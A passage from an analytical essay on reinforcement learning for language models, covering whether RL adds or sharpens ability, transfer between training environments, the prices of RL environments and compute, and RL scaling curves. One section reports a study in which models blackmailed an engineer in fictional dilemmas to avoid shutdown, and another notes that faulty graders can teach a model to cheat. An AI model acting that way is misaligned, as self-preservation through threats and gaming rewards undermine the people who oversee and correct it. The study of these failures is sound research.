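Another reply is that companies only need RL to produce an excellent AI researcher, which can then invent a better way of learning. In December 2025 Patel thought this was very implausible, though by November 2026 he had changed his mind about how soon AI would match the best researchers. He also argued that a company expecting to automate research soon would not bother teaching its models PowerPoint. This is weak evidence, because PowerPoint skills bring in revenue now, whatever the company expects later.

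The reply that matters most for repairs is that training in enough varied environments will teach a model how to learn in general. Patel describes this as the labs' bet. After millions of tasks in thousands of environments, a model would have learned to find its way around an unfamiliar system, notice an error and try something else. What it learned about browsers and spreadsheets in particular would be almost incidental. If so, a model trained in more environments should cope better with a tool it has never seen, and some researchers have tested this prediction.

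### Does RL add ability or sharpen it?

The usual test for elicitation is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If RL only brings out existing ability, it should raise pass@1 but hardly change pass@*k* at a large *k*, such as 256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics problems. It made similar comparisons for code and for questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.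 RL had apparently made the model concentrate on approaches that usually worked and abandon some that worked only occasionally.

A base model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest problems that the models solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these and produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) attributes the whole effect to lucky answers. In its tests, RL helps at every value of *k* when an attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Yue and colleagues' 25 problems are too few to rule out lucky guessing on harder tests.

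*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved them on 23.5% of single attempts on average, and it solved every one at least once within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from a short period of RL came from formatting. Longer training added a real but modest gain in reasoning.

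The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for much longer than usual, reported solving problems that its base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling. *Yue and colleagues* had mostly studied shorter runs on single-answer problems, and they suggested that more training, or practice in multi-step environments, might do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems at the edge of a model's ability give it no signal to learn from, which may also cause ordinary RL to get stuck.

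The cleanest evidence that RL can produce new reasoning strategies comes from an experiment with an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule, for example, shortens "dff" to "b". During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. For the harder strings, applying the rules one at a time took more tokens than that.

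The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, although its training had not included those levels. It improved first by getting better at single rules, and later by merging several rules into one valid step and reusing those shortcuts on other strings. A comparison model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts improved faster at the start but then stopped improving, because it also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in those attempts.

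The token limit partly explains this result, since a base model with more tokens might have solved the same strings the slow way. But Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits. The model also used some of the shortcuts on a type of problem that had never required them in training.

However, the shortcuts were made of rules that the model already knew. *Select and Improve* (2026) shows what happens when a model hasn't seen a useful method before RL. It used two types of problem, one best solved by working forwards and the other by working backwards. Models that had seen only one method got better at that method but made essentially no progress on the other type of problem. A model that had seen both quickly learned which to use where.

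These experiments make the strong version of the elicitation view hard to defend, at least for long training runs. RL can combine known steps into procedures that the pretrained model would almost never produce. It is much less clear whether RL can teach the model a step it lacks. If it can't, a repair loop would eventually have to wait for better pretraining.

### Training in one environment, testing in another

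None of this establishes that practice on one job improves another. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested that directly with five environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They trained a model in one at a time and tested it in all five. The results for a 7-billion-weight model were:

| Trained in | Gain in that environment (percentage points) | Average gain in the other four |
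|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by search) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points on tasks it trained on and 3.4 points on other tasks, so roughly a twelfth of the improvement carried over. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model.

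The averages hide both gains and losses. Training on search raised the 7-billion-weight model's shopping score by 18.5 points. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole request into the search box. Afterwards it searched for the key details, which also helps with shopping. Training on the grid world lowered the model's shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on this list, which the shop doesn't provide.

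In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found losses more often than gains. They used a different 8-billion-weight model and four environments, two of which also appear in the table. After training in the online shop, their model's success rate in the household environment fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. After training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, its success rate in the shop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The difference from Xi and colleagues' results could come from the models, the environments or the starting points, and neither study can show which.

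The researchers reduced the loss of other skills by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw during training, so that it had to pick out what mattered. This raised the Sokoban-trained model's score in the shop from 15.0% to 24.8%, still below its score before that training. Realism mattered less than one might expect, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved other skills better than training in the simulated household did.

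Liu and colleagues also found that showing the model examples from an environment before RL protected its performance there when it later trained on another environment. When the examples included shopping, training on Sokoban lowered the model's shopping score by only about 4 points instead of 19. But the examples left out Sokoban, and the model's performance on it fell more during later shopping training than it did without the examples.

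These are small models practising in one environment at a time, whereas a leading lab trains a far larger model in thousands at once. There is better evidence for the bet on variety, which concerns training in many environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a model trained on 20,000 coding problems from one environment with a model trained on 20,000 spread over four. The second model did better on mathematics tests. Since both had the same number of problems, variety seems to have made the difference. However, this is a single comparison with an 8-billion-weight model, and mathematics is fairly close to code.

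*EnvFactory* (2026) finds that performance on unfamiliar tools improves when the number of environments rises from 50 to 75, and again when it rises to 85. It describes the smaller second gain as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a constant benefit per environment would also make the second gain smaller. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether returns diminish, which is a crucial question for a repair loop.

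*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "more environments" for three different things: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and worlds with new rules. It argues that general agents need worlds with new rules, since agents often fail when the rules change. A company could therefore buy ten thousand tasks and get very little variety if they all share the same rules.

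Transfer also depends on the subject. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, and minimal transfer for less common subjects such as abstract logic. Training only on very hard problems can also harm performance on easier, related ones. The differences between subjects may favour the direct route a little, because building an environment mostly involves writing and testing code. Repairs to coding ability should therefore help with further repairs more than average transfer would suggest, though they may not help much with law or logistics.

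### From short tasks to long ones

Companies would save a great deal if training on one-hour tasks prepared a model for one-month tasks. Patel doubts that it does, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to handle long ones. Patel infers that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long tasks, and asks how agents that can't make that step could go from office exercises to building a company. He says he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, because context length is only the amount of text a model handles at once, and a model can do badly on a long text for reasons unrelated to its ability to plan.

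There is some reason for optimism, because sharpening skills that a model already has can let it complete long tasks that it almost always failed before. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task about 67% of the time. In a benchmark score, this improvement looks the same as a new ability.

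Long problems require both reliability on single steps and the ability to carry results correctly from one step to the next. *h1* (2025) distinguishes these two abilities. Its method links short problems into chains and trains on progressively longer chains. Both abilities improved, as did performance on harder problems that were not built from short ones.

Xi and colleagues tested something similar inside each environment by training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones. In the online shop, success on the hard tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, nearly as much as with training on the hard tasks. On search questions it rose only from 10.4% to 21.1%. Training on easy tasks can evidently produce large gains on harder ones in the same environment. But these tasks take a few dozen actions at most, so the results provide little evidence about work that lasts a month, where instructions change and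 early mistakes may not show up for weeks.

### Training on the test and teaching the reasons

The most detailed public account of a leading lab fixing a flaw in its models concerns behaviour rather than skill. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several fixes and checked each one on separate audits as well as on the original test.

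The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Its rate of bad behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on dilemmas so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audits, so the test score alone would have overstated the improvement.

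The best training data looked quite different, consisting of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. With 3 million tokens of this material, the model did as well on the test as it had with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it did better on the audits. The quality of the data made a large difference. Without a step in which Claude rewrote its first answers to match Anthropic's principles for it, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

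In most of these experiments, the model imitated written examples instead of learning by RL, although Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in RL. In one experiment that did use RL, the researchers took ordinary conversations about harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. The model then improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, where it does have tools. This fits the other evidence that variety helps, and the variety here took very little effort to add.

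Accounting skills may not spread in the same way as good conduct. A model can apply one principle of honesty in thousands of situations, but knowing why a ledger must balance doesn't help it find a particular company's receipts. In both cases, a company can find out whether a repair transfers only by testing the model on something that resembles neither its training nor the test that prompted the repair.

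### Which skills a model can grind

Builders can make useful environments for only some kinds of work. In his 2026 essay, Patel argues that the work must be both verifiable and "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt the same task in parallel, each from an identical starting point.

GRPO's comparison between attempts is of little use if they began in different circumstances. A code repository is ideal because a computer can make a thousand identical copies of it. An election has a verifiable result, but nobody can rerun it with a different speech each time. A business launch or a lawsuit can't be rerun either, and its result may take years to arrive.

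Patel developed the idea to explain why models had been slower to learn to operate a computer through its screen than to write code. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop is easy, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, so someone has to build a copy of the shop first. He mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual material in pretraining, and predicts rapid progress once models can build accurate copies themselves.

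Computer use is no longer clearly a weakness. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude Fable 5 succeeded 86.0% of the time on this set of fairly short tasks, and the best system of any kind scored 90.2%.

Longer tasks are harder. Epoch AI describes the successor, OSWorld 2.0, as 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has many checkpoints, so an agent can earn partial credit without finishing. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists Claude Opus 5 with 77.67% partial credit but only 44.33% of tasks fully completed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on a revised version, OSWorld 2.1, but this is also partial credit, on a subset of tasks that don't need the internet. Steel.dev warns that the releases differ in tasks and grading. Its highest score for full completion is 32.0%, for a model that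 Snorkel AI lists at 39.25%.

*OSWorld2.0* reports that agents seldom struggle with clicking or typing, but they still lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives partway through a task, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check their work. Training them in a more accurate copy of an app such as Slack wouldn't obviously fix any of these problems.

The rise in scores fits Patel's account, since it came after companies had started building copies of websites and office programs in large numbers. But it doesn't confirm his account, because the models' vision and general ability were improving over the same period. A benchmark also has to be resettable to give every model the same test, so OSWorld 2.0 runs on 31 websites hosted by its makers. High scores there show that models can learn grindable work, but not how quickly they will improve in the domains where Patel expects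 slow progress.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scores on the Remote Labor Index, a broader test of paid work, have also risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis (新智元, 2026, *AI打工大排行*). A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

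In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so more than half of the gain since October 2025 came with one new version.

This may not be transfer on a large scale, because nobody outside the labs knows which environments the models trained in. As far as anyone outside the labs knows, the models did not train on these 240 projects, but they may have trained on similar work. Companies now sell environments for many kinds of professional work, and a model that has practised on hundreds of architectural drawings could do well on new ones without having learned anything general.

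Elicitation is another possible explanation, and it needn't involve training. In the July round, a second agent reviewed the first one's work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it was acceptable or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while other models were limited to $50. According to 新智元, the index's makers think the checking turned extra spending into better work. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore came from better use of the models' existing abilities.

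Anthropic reports that between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, scores rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on a test of simulated robotics and from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts. These gains and the one on freelance work could have come from a single general advance, perhaps in vision, or from separate sets of environments for each task. The breadth of the improvement therefore also doesn't show whether training on one task improved the others.

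An experiment could test this by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one on every available environment and the other on all except those for, say, architecture and computer-aided design. Both would then attempt the architectural projects with the same software and budget. If the second copy did nearly as well as the first, the other environments must have either supplied most of the skill or brought out skill the model already had from pretraining. A third copy with no RL, given many attempts at each project, would help distinguish these two possibilities. If the second copy did much worse, the better explanation would be coverage, meaning direct training on that kind of task. At the scale of a leading model the experiment would be expensive, and only the companies that have the models and the lists of environments could run it.

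There is some evidence that the index overstates how well models would do as employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its staff. Freelance projects come with a written brief and all the necessary files, because a stranger has to be able to do them. Much of the work inside an organisation comes without these, so Patel's point about the biologist's slides still partly applies to it.

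## What environments cost and how fast they can be supplied

If each repair mostly improves the kind of work it targets, a company needs a great many repairs to produce a generally capable model. Whether it can get them depends on what environments cost and how quickly people can make good ones.

### Prices

The most detailed public source on prices is a set of interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. Several interviewees said that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and that a rare, especially complex software task can cost $20,000. Contracts often came to six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders independently said that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive tasks as for tasks the vendor can also sell to other labs.

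Labs also pay for the simulated software that tasks run in. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of a website at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which would come to several million dollars. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. A lab buys a copy once and reuses it for later models, so the cost is spread over every task that runs in it. A $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000.

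Chinese prices are in the same range. In November 2026 虎嗅网 reported that a record of real user behaviour could sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of a complete piece of office work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). The comparison is loose, because these are recordings of people working rather than tasks with graders.

### Total spending

Figures for the whole industry are much less reliable. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Investor Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and projects that the company's total will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would give only $250 million. Both reports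 could be right, since the $1 billion was a plan and Wing VC's estimate covers contracts with only certain vendors.

The best-documented figures for 2026 come from Mercor, the data company whose legal environments were described earlier. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. In November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation.

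These sums include everything Mercor sells, such as experts' time spent grading answers, so they don't show how much was spent on environments. Figures for China don't separate out environments either. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million. The two estimates probably count different purchases.

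Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Even if it meets that forecast, the direct costs of its services, now mostly payments to contractors, will still take 44% of revenue in 2030.

This suggests that much of the growth in supply has come from hiring, which can't sustain an explosion by itself. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company also spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. But that comparison presumably leaves out the contractors, who cost far more than the employees.

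### A billion-dollar budget

At $1,000 each, one million tasks would cost $1 billion. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, about one-fortieth as many. The pool for Reflection AI's Beam also has about one million tasks, but Reflection AI generated many of them with models and presumably paid far less than $1,000 per task on average.

The lab then has to pay for training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated this cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written for Mechanize, a company that sells environments. They expected a typical rollout to reach 500,000 tokens by mid-2026. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output in 2025, one rollout costs $7.50 and a group of 64 costs $480. They assumed a lab uses each task in five training or research runs, which brings the total to $2,400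 per task. Training on the million tasks would therefore cost $2.4 billion, on top of the $1 billion to buy them.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates a much lower cost of $10 to $1,000 in compute per task. The table shows what each estimate implies for a lab that spends $1 billion on tasks.

| Price per task | Tasks bought | Compute at $2,400 per task | Compute at $10 to $1,000 per task |
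|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion | $50 million to $5 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion | $10 million to $1 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | $5 million to $500 million |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million | $500,000 to $50 million |

Both compute figures in the bottom row are probably too low, because a $20,000 task is likely to need longer rollouts than a $200 one.

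When compute costs this much, buying cheaper tasks can cost a lab more overall. Suppose one vendor sells tasks for $200 and half of them are faulty, while another charges $1,000 and only a tenth are faulty. If the lab spends $2,400 of compute on every task, each sound task costs it $5,200 from the first vendor and about $3,800 from the second. The first vendor is better value only if compute costs less than $800 per task. Greenblatt's range includes $800, so the disagreement about compute affects which tasks a lab should buy.

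The calculation assumes that the lab keeps training on faulty tasks, but it would notice many of the impossible ones on first use, when all 64 rollouts failed, and could drop them after spending $480. If it caught every fault this way, the cheap vendor would be slightly better value even at Mechanize's figures, at about $3,300 per sound task against $3,600 for the expensive vendor. The case for expensive tasks therefore depends on faults that labs miss, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers, which can also teach the model to cheat.

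Labs do miss such faults. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI checked 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that people had already screened by hand, and found substantial problems in 59.4% of them. The benchmark's other tasks may be better, but benchmark makers usually check their work more carefully than someone producing training tasks by the thousand.

Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that within about a year labs would be spending a few thousand dollars per task and moving away from automatically generated tasks. They reasoned that data and compute complement each other, so a lab that spends heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of its money. The prediction also suited Mechanize's business. By January 2026 most prices were still $2,000 or less, and Reflection AI later concluded that only its own automated pipelines could supply enough good tasks. That is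 only one company's experience, but it counts against the predicted move away from automatically generated tasks.

### Why the compute estimates differ

Mechanize's estimate works out to 320 rollouts per task (five uses with 64 rollouts each), which is within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Greenblatt assumed. The estimates differ in the cost of one rollout, which is $7.50 for Mechanize and $0.10 to $1 for Greenblatt.

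The length of each attempt explains part of the gap. Erdil and colleagues say that an attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task took about 20,000 tokens, which would cost $0.30 at their price, within Greenblatt's range. The leading training tasks of mid-2025 took about 100,000 tokens, or $1.50. Erdil and colleagues reached 500,000 by assuming that lengths would keep growing fivefold a year. Much of their figure is therefore a forecast about hard tasks, and labs also train on many short ones.

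The other difference is the price per token. A lab that trains on its own chips pays for hardware and electricity, not the retail price, which includes a profit margin. Erdil and colleagues deliberately used the retail price because a lab could have sold the same computing time to customers. This is reasonable when customers want more computing time than the lab can supply, but it overstates the cost of using chips that would otherwise be idle.

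Beam's training run provides a rough check. At $7.50 each, its 100 million rollouts would have cost $750 million, enough to rent about 370,000 Nvidia H100 chips for four weeks, assuming $3 an hour per chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so Reflection AI would have needed nearly 2% of it, which is hard to believe of a young company. Greenblatt's range implies a much more plausible 5,000 to 50,000 chips. His estimate therefore looks closer for the average task, though Mechanize's could still be right for the longest ones.

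### What limits supply

There are enough experts in total to fill a billion-dollar order, though some specialists are much scarcer than others. If two thirds of the price of a $1,000 task goes to contractors at $100 an hour, that pays for a little under seven hours of work. A million such tasks would take about 3,300 people working full-time for a year, and Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts.

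One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality is. Contractors may hand the work to a chatbot, so someone has to check for this. A good reviewer needs to know both the profession and what current models find difficult, and few people know both well. Another founder said the only thing limiting the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

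Huxiu describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan, or less than 50 cents. About 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. American vendors also have quality problems. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" uses AI to throw together a buggy copy of a website, resulting in a large number of useless environments.

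Buyers have responded in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, requires them to use standard software in most subjects and has built a platform to manage them. Anthropic is often a startup's first customer and sometimes advises on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel think OpenAI uses fewer vendors and is building its own team for human data. Handshake AI, a vendor, has hired about 800 experts full-time, according to Huxiu. These measures should improve quality, but organisations take time to build, and contracts with experts typically last at least a quarter.

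The material needed to build environments can also be scarce. Google has tightened its limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to copy. Coding environments need code that the model hasn't already seen, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed startups just to get their private repositories.

Even a perfect task stops being useful once the model masters it. Suppose a lab keeps a pool of one million tasks and its model masters half of them in a year. At $1,000 per task, keeping the pool the same size costs $500 million a year. If the model improves twice as fast, it costs $1 billion a year. An acceleration would therefore increase the demand for new tasks, and on the direct route it would stall unless supply accelerated too, probably through models building more of the environments.

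The loss is limited because the simulated software stays useful longer than the tasks. Vendors can build harder tasks in the same copy of Slack next year, and labs feed records of old rollouts into later training. A task that no longer challenges the best model may still teach a weaker one, so a vendor without an exclusive contract can sell it to labs further behind. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese customers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). American vendors may lose access to that market. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US government can use existing law to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese labs.

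### Does each improvement cost more than the last?

Costs are likely to rise. A company has to examine ten times as many sessions to find a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions as to find one that happens once in 100. Longer tasks take experts longer to write, solve and check, and the model learns less from each token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, whereas RL may need thousands or millions of tokens to produce one score. When rollouts grow from 20,000 tokens to 500,000, the model generates 25 times as much text for each pass or fail.

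Builders can also cut costs by combining existing copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor into a more realistic workplace, instead of building one from scratch. Greenblatt expects companies to keep learning how to make better environments for the same money, and thinks this could matter more than bigger budgets. He also suspects that these lessons will carry over less well to models several years away than other algorithmic progress will.

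Public data can't show which effect is stronger, because labs don't publish what they paid for successive sets of environments or how much each set improved the model. Mercor's result with GLM 4.7 gives one data point. At market prices, the 1,800 training tasks would have cost between $360,000 and $3.6 million, and the model's corporate law score rose by 22 percentage points. Each percentage point would therefore have cost about $16,000 to $160,000, excluding compute.

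The answer also depends on how improvement is measured. A task that takes a week to complete may cost 20 times as much to build as one that takes an hour, but a model that can do a week's work unaided is worth far more to its users. So the cost per benchmark point could rise for years even as the cost per dollar of useful work falls.

### Cost and speed

Environments are expensive, but improvement need not be slow. A company pays to train a model once, and every copy then has the skill, whereas each new accountant has to be trained separately. If the million-task programme cost $3.4 billion and the model had 500 million users, the cost would be under $7 per user.

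The sums are also small compared with what labs already spend. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. One billion dollars of tasks would be about 5% of that, and the $19 billion would already cover the training compute. Greenblatt had suggested that a company could reasonably spend a similar share, 5% of its total spending, on environments. A lab that found environments unusually valuable could afford several times more.

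More money can speed up some of the work. Foody writes that the team at Deeptune, a startup that Mercor acquired in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Ten such teams could presumably do the same work in a few months, because each application can be copied separately, though the quality problems would get worse, as they do whenever a vendor grows quickly.

Long tasks slow down training. Beam's run lasted four weeks, which is enough time for 3,360 consecutive rollouts of 12 minutes each, but only 28 that take a day and none that take a month. A lab can run any number of attempts in parallel, and training systems can overlap one round with the next. But a model can't learn from the result of an attempt until it finishes, and it needs many rounds of learning to get good at something hard.

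Simulation removes the delay when a task consists mostly of waiting. The clock in a copy of an accounting system can jump from the first of the month to the last in a second. Simulation doesn't shorten a task that needs a month of computation, or a drug trial that no simulator can yet replace. A lab with ten times the budget could run ten times as many attempts at these tasks, but would wait just as long for the first result.

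## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

A lab that doubles its RL budget can run twice as many attempts at its tasks, but the model may improve a lot or hardly at all, depending on how far training has gone, how good the RL method is, and how good the model was before RL began.

### A curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large public study of how performance changes with RL compute. It used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, or about seven months on the 80 chips used in a typical run. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

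After an early phase of rapid gains, the average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, and R is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B is the steepness of the climb. In the study's longest run B was about 1.7, which gives these values:

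| RL compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | nearly 100% |

Increasing RL compute from a tenth of the midpoint to the midpoint brings 48% of the eventual gain. The next tenfold increase brings another 48%, and the one after that only about 2%. A company that judged RL by its results near the midpoint would expect far too much from the next large increase in compute.

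The S-shaped curve is useful for forecasting. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run, it closely predicted the second half. It put the ceiling at 64.5%, and the model was levelling off near 65%. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same 50,000 hours.

This ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems, not to RL in general. Still, it means a company can't keep improving a model indefinitely by putting more compute into the same tasks. A capability explosion would require something else to keep raising the ceiling.

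### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also changed the training method one part at a time. The largest single improvement came from calculating the model's last layer more precisely, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. One group of chips generates the rollouts while another updates the weights, and small rounding errors had led the two groups to compute slightly different probabilities for each token.

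A better formula for the weight update raised the model's final score, as did larger batches and longer answers. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score. Using a larger model also helped a great deal. Llama 4 Scout, which combines 16 expert networks, outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute.

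Other changes mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. One let the chips keep generating rollouts while the weights were being updated, which reduced idle time. Penalties for long answers and different ways of normalising the scores also made little difference to the final result.

The distinction between ceiling and speed is less clear than this suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time. Most of the reversals left the ceiling within the margin of error of 2 percentage points and mainly affected speed. The benefits of these choices overlap, so a lab that has already adopted most of them would gain less from the next one than the separate tests suggest.

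Small experiments can also make the wrong method look better, because small batches and short answers do better at first but worse later. This matters for the research route to an explosion, because AI researchers with limited compute would have to choose between methods using small experiments. Fitting curves helps, since it can reveal a higher ceiling before the model reaches it. But even the smaller comparisons in this study took about 3,500 GPU-hours each.

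### Why the shape is hard to see

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fitted a different curve in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics and found that the failure rate fell by a roughly constant proportion each time compute grew tenfold. For example, if one tenfold increase cut failures from 50% to 40%, the next would cut them to 32%. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion weights.

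Tan and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of training held fixed, a model could see each problem up to 25 times with no significant loss of performance. At 100 repetitions it began to overfit, doing well on the training problems at the expense of new ones. A lab can therefore use more compute, up to a point, without buying more tasks. But the benefits were mostly limited to mathematics. Scores on code and science rose only marginally, and the larger models got worse at a logic puzzle.

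Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) includes charts of RL training for a commercial model, though Meta chose what to publish. On the training tasks, each tenfold increase in RL steps raised the pass rate by the same number of percentage points. These gains must eventually shrink, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly.

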